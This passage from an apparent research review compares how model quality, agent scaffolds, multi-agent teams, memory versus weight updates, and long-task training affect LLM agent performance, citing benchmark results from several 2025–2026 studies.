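Other studies report far larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% with a general-purpose one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 points for the same model on GAIA, the test of general assistants. Some of these gaps may come from faulty connections between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han describe one scaffold whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when its operators connected it properly.

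Results on software tasks may also not carry over to other work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree on which models are best, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing, though both estimates are very uncertain. A bad scaffold can ruin a good model's results, but on software tasks a user gains little by switching between good scaffolds.

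### When several agents share the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team, using the same tools, prompts and amount of computing. Team scores ranged from 80.8% higher than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, to 70.0% lower, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Every type of team did worse than a single agent on the planning tasks. Teams whose agents worked independently also let through far more errors than teams with a coordinator that checked the results.

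Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) point out that chance can produce part of this pattern. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky run by the single agent raises that agent's score and lowers the team's gain.

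They tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The team consisted of a coordinator, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on output, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the team had a serious flaw, because its coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the requested changes exactly as written. The experiment shows how easily information gets lost between agents, but a better-designed team might have done better.

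Any advantage that teams of agents have may come simply from using more computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents and teams with the same reasoning budget, and the single agents did at least as well. Teams became competitive when a single agent could no longer make good use of its context. The Navier–Stokes problem suited OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents because they could explore many approaches at once and a few good ideas were enough. OpenAI did not report what one agent could have done with the same computing.

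### Learning from one job to the next

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested leading models on series of related jobs. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. To separate learning from existing skill, the researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated

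gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of earlier questions in its context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it kept itself. ACE, a dedicated memory system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. When the database changed halfway through the series, agents often struggled to give up outdated beliefs, even though feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

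The full record beat the model's own notes here, as it did in ARC-AGI-3, but it grows with every job and eventually won't fit in the context window. Updating the model's weights avoids that problem. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single software project or set of apps. They scored a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on its first attempts at each task, then let it learn from the results before the next task.

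| What changed between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, through reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Record of earlier attempts in the prompt | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The record helped most. Adding weight updates gained another 2.2 points, which could be chance. But with a different rule for choosing which attempts to keep, the updates helped in all 20 comparisons, by 6.3 points on average.

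The two kinds of learning also affected behaviour differently. Agents with a record of earlier attempts looked things up less often because they already knew the environment, but they also skipped checks they still needed. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Updating the weights by training on results restored much of the checking, while lookups stayed low. This suggests that the record supplies facts about the environment, while training teaches the agent to use them carefully.

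Both kinds of learning relied on automatic grading of every attempt, and Patel's podcast has no such grading. The agents also stayed in one environment, so the test can't show whether they improved at unfamiliar work.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether memory helps with puzzles in which an agent must infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Each agent saw each of 25 rules eight times, always with new grids, and received penalties for wrong answers and for requesting examples. The researchers measured how much lower its total penalty was than that of the same agent with its memory wiped.

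Keeping its own notes gave Qwen3.5-9B no measurable savings on familiar rules. Training its weights instead saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on rules it had never seen. With expert instructions on what to store, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 74% on familiar rules but only 7% on new ones, a saving that could be due to chance.

This is the best evidence for Patel's side, because the notes helped at most with old tasks, while the weight updates improved performance on new ones. But Qwen learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, which had expert guidance, and that is more like watching a skilled colleague than learning from one's own results. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and having the model teach itself, but neither worked.

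Learning something new can also erase older skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods of teaching Qwen3-8B three unrelated subjects in turn. One method, which rewrites the prompt, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. The only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects was a form of fine-tuning in which the model's previous version serves as its teacher. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated facts, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards, the problem Douglas raised about the thumbs-up.

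Notes can also hurt performance when a company changes models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a finding that a model can do worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes contain shortcuts that suited the model that wrote them.

### Practising on longer tasks

Developers could also try to train a model for long jobs before release. Patel worried that this would require a custom training environment for every skill and take a decade. Douglas expected training tasks to become much longer within a year or two. He gave "make money on the internet" as an example of a broad goal with a clear measure of success.

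Long tasks are hard to learn from because almost every attempt fails, which leaves few successes to reinforce. Suppose a job has four stages, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It needs 16 full attempts on average to succeed once. If the program can save the work after each correct stage and retry only the next one, the model needs about two tries per stage, the equivalent of two full attempts.

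*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to long programming tasks. The system saves intermediate states, and a checker helps choose where to resume a failed attempt. Qwen3.8-27B trained this way scored 13.9 points higher on three benchmarks of long coding tasks than it did after standard reinforcement learning, and each training step took 39.5% less time. The starting model was the same in both cases, so the standard training method was limiting its performance.

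*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents partial credit during a task for opening relevant files and for bringing test results closer to the desired state. This directly rewards discovery and the use of feedback, and agents improved substantially on two kinds of long software task.

*QwenGyre* (2026) describes other problems with practice runs that last several hours. A few slow runs can hold up all the others and leave expensive processors idle. Compaction and helper agents also split a run into many branching records, which makes it harder to trace which decisions led to a result.

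Training on longer examples does not always produce a better agent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared training runs that used examples of up to 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. The models scored 25%, 29% and 26% on Terminal-Bench, and training took 22, 35 and 51 hours. The score differences are small and may be due to chance. Training on half of the long examples, chosen for their quality, gave more reliable results than using all of them. Even the longest examples were far shorter than an average attempt in SWE-Marathon, which uses 27.2 million tokens.

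### Model, scaffold or practice?

The strongest evidence that a scaffold can limit an agent comes from ARC-AGI-3, where the same model scored 36 points higher once the scaffold stopped deleting its reasoning. That change repaired a defect. Codex already keeps a model's reasoning and uses compaction, so its users can't expect a gain of that size from the same change.

The argument that the model matters more than the scaffold is that better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of software tasks depending on the scaffold, while results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Even the lowest Opus result was almost 20 points above Sonnet's best. The paper also cites figures from Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds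 with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. The larger number of models probably doesn't explain this difference, since a group of twelve usually has a range only about 40% wider than a group of five if the underlying variation is the same.

The models may have these limits because they have had too little good practice. The SPROUT result supports this most directly, because better practice improved a model without changing its size. Among leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on the business workflows in AutomationBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% after what OpenAI calls "targeted training for professional environments". OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the training may account for only part of the rise.

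The evidence suggests that the model is the main limit within a single job, as long as the scaffold preserves what the agent has learned. Too little useful practice is a likely cause of this limit, but the controlled evidence for that comes from fairly small open models.

The scaffold matters more between jobs. In a familiar environment, a record of past work gave the largest gains, which supports Bricken's emphasis on context. Only weight updates clearly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, as Patel would expect, and those updates used a stronger model as teacher. Douglas's question remains open for the strongest models, because the experiments that updated weights between tasks used models with only 8 or 9 billion parameters.
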